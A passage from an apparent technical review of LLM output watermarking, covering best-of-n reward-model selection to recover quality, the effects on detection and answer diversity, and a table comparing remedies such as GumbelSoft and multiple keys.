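To repair the damage, Verma and colleagues generated several watermarked replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Two candidates largely restored truthfulness, safety and willingness to answer, and with four the models matched or beat their unmarked versions on truthfulness. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the better of two independent replies scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four scores 1.03. The repair works if the watermark lowered the average reward by less than this gain. Choosing the most predictable candidate didn't help.

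The comparison favors the watermarked models because each unmarked model got only one attempt. Choosing among several replies would have improved the unmarked models' results too, so the watermark probably still makes replies somewhat worse.

Detection hardly changed. For Llama with the Gumbel scheme, the miss rate rose from 2.5% to 3.3% when the reward model chose between two candidates. But the false positive rates in these tests were between 4% and 10%, which is too high for most uses. The Gumbel scheme also needed a change much like GumbelSoft's, because otherwise all the candidates would have been identical.

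The repair requires generating two to four times as much text, and it can narrow the answers again. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and the reward model scores that answer highest, the top-scoring of four independent candidates will be that answer 97% of the time. Verma and colleagues found no loss in the variety of words across all their replies, but that doesn't measure how much the answers to a single question vary.

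The table compares the remedies. An asterisk marks effects that are predicted from the arguments above and have not been tested directly.

| Remedy | Watermark | Score from repeated answers | Sampling audit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Usually stronger | Gains only if the variety tracks doubt* | Measures a different rate* | Nonsense and broken code |
| List with probabilities | Unclear* | Misleading if list items count as samples* | More varied test prompts* | Some loss of quality |
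| Soft Preference Learning | Probably stronger* | Better calibration; ranking untested | May bring rare replies within reach* | Retraining; worse on easy problems |
| MoDA | Gains only from variety within a role* | No gain without roles* | More kinds of reply to examine* | Retraining |
| Calibration rewards | Possibly weaker* | Better ranking and calibration | Little effect* | Needs questions with known answers |
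| Watermark plus classifier | Better detection | No effect* | No effect* | Weak after paraphrasing |
| GumbelSoft | Almost as strong | Restores part of the variation* | Restores part of the variation* | Slight distortion |
| Many keys | Needs more text* | Restores most of the variation* | Restores most of the variation* | Detector tries every key |
| Best of two to four marked replies | Almost unchanged | Can narrow answers again* | Makes bad replies rarer and harder to find* | Two to four times the generation |
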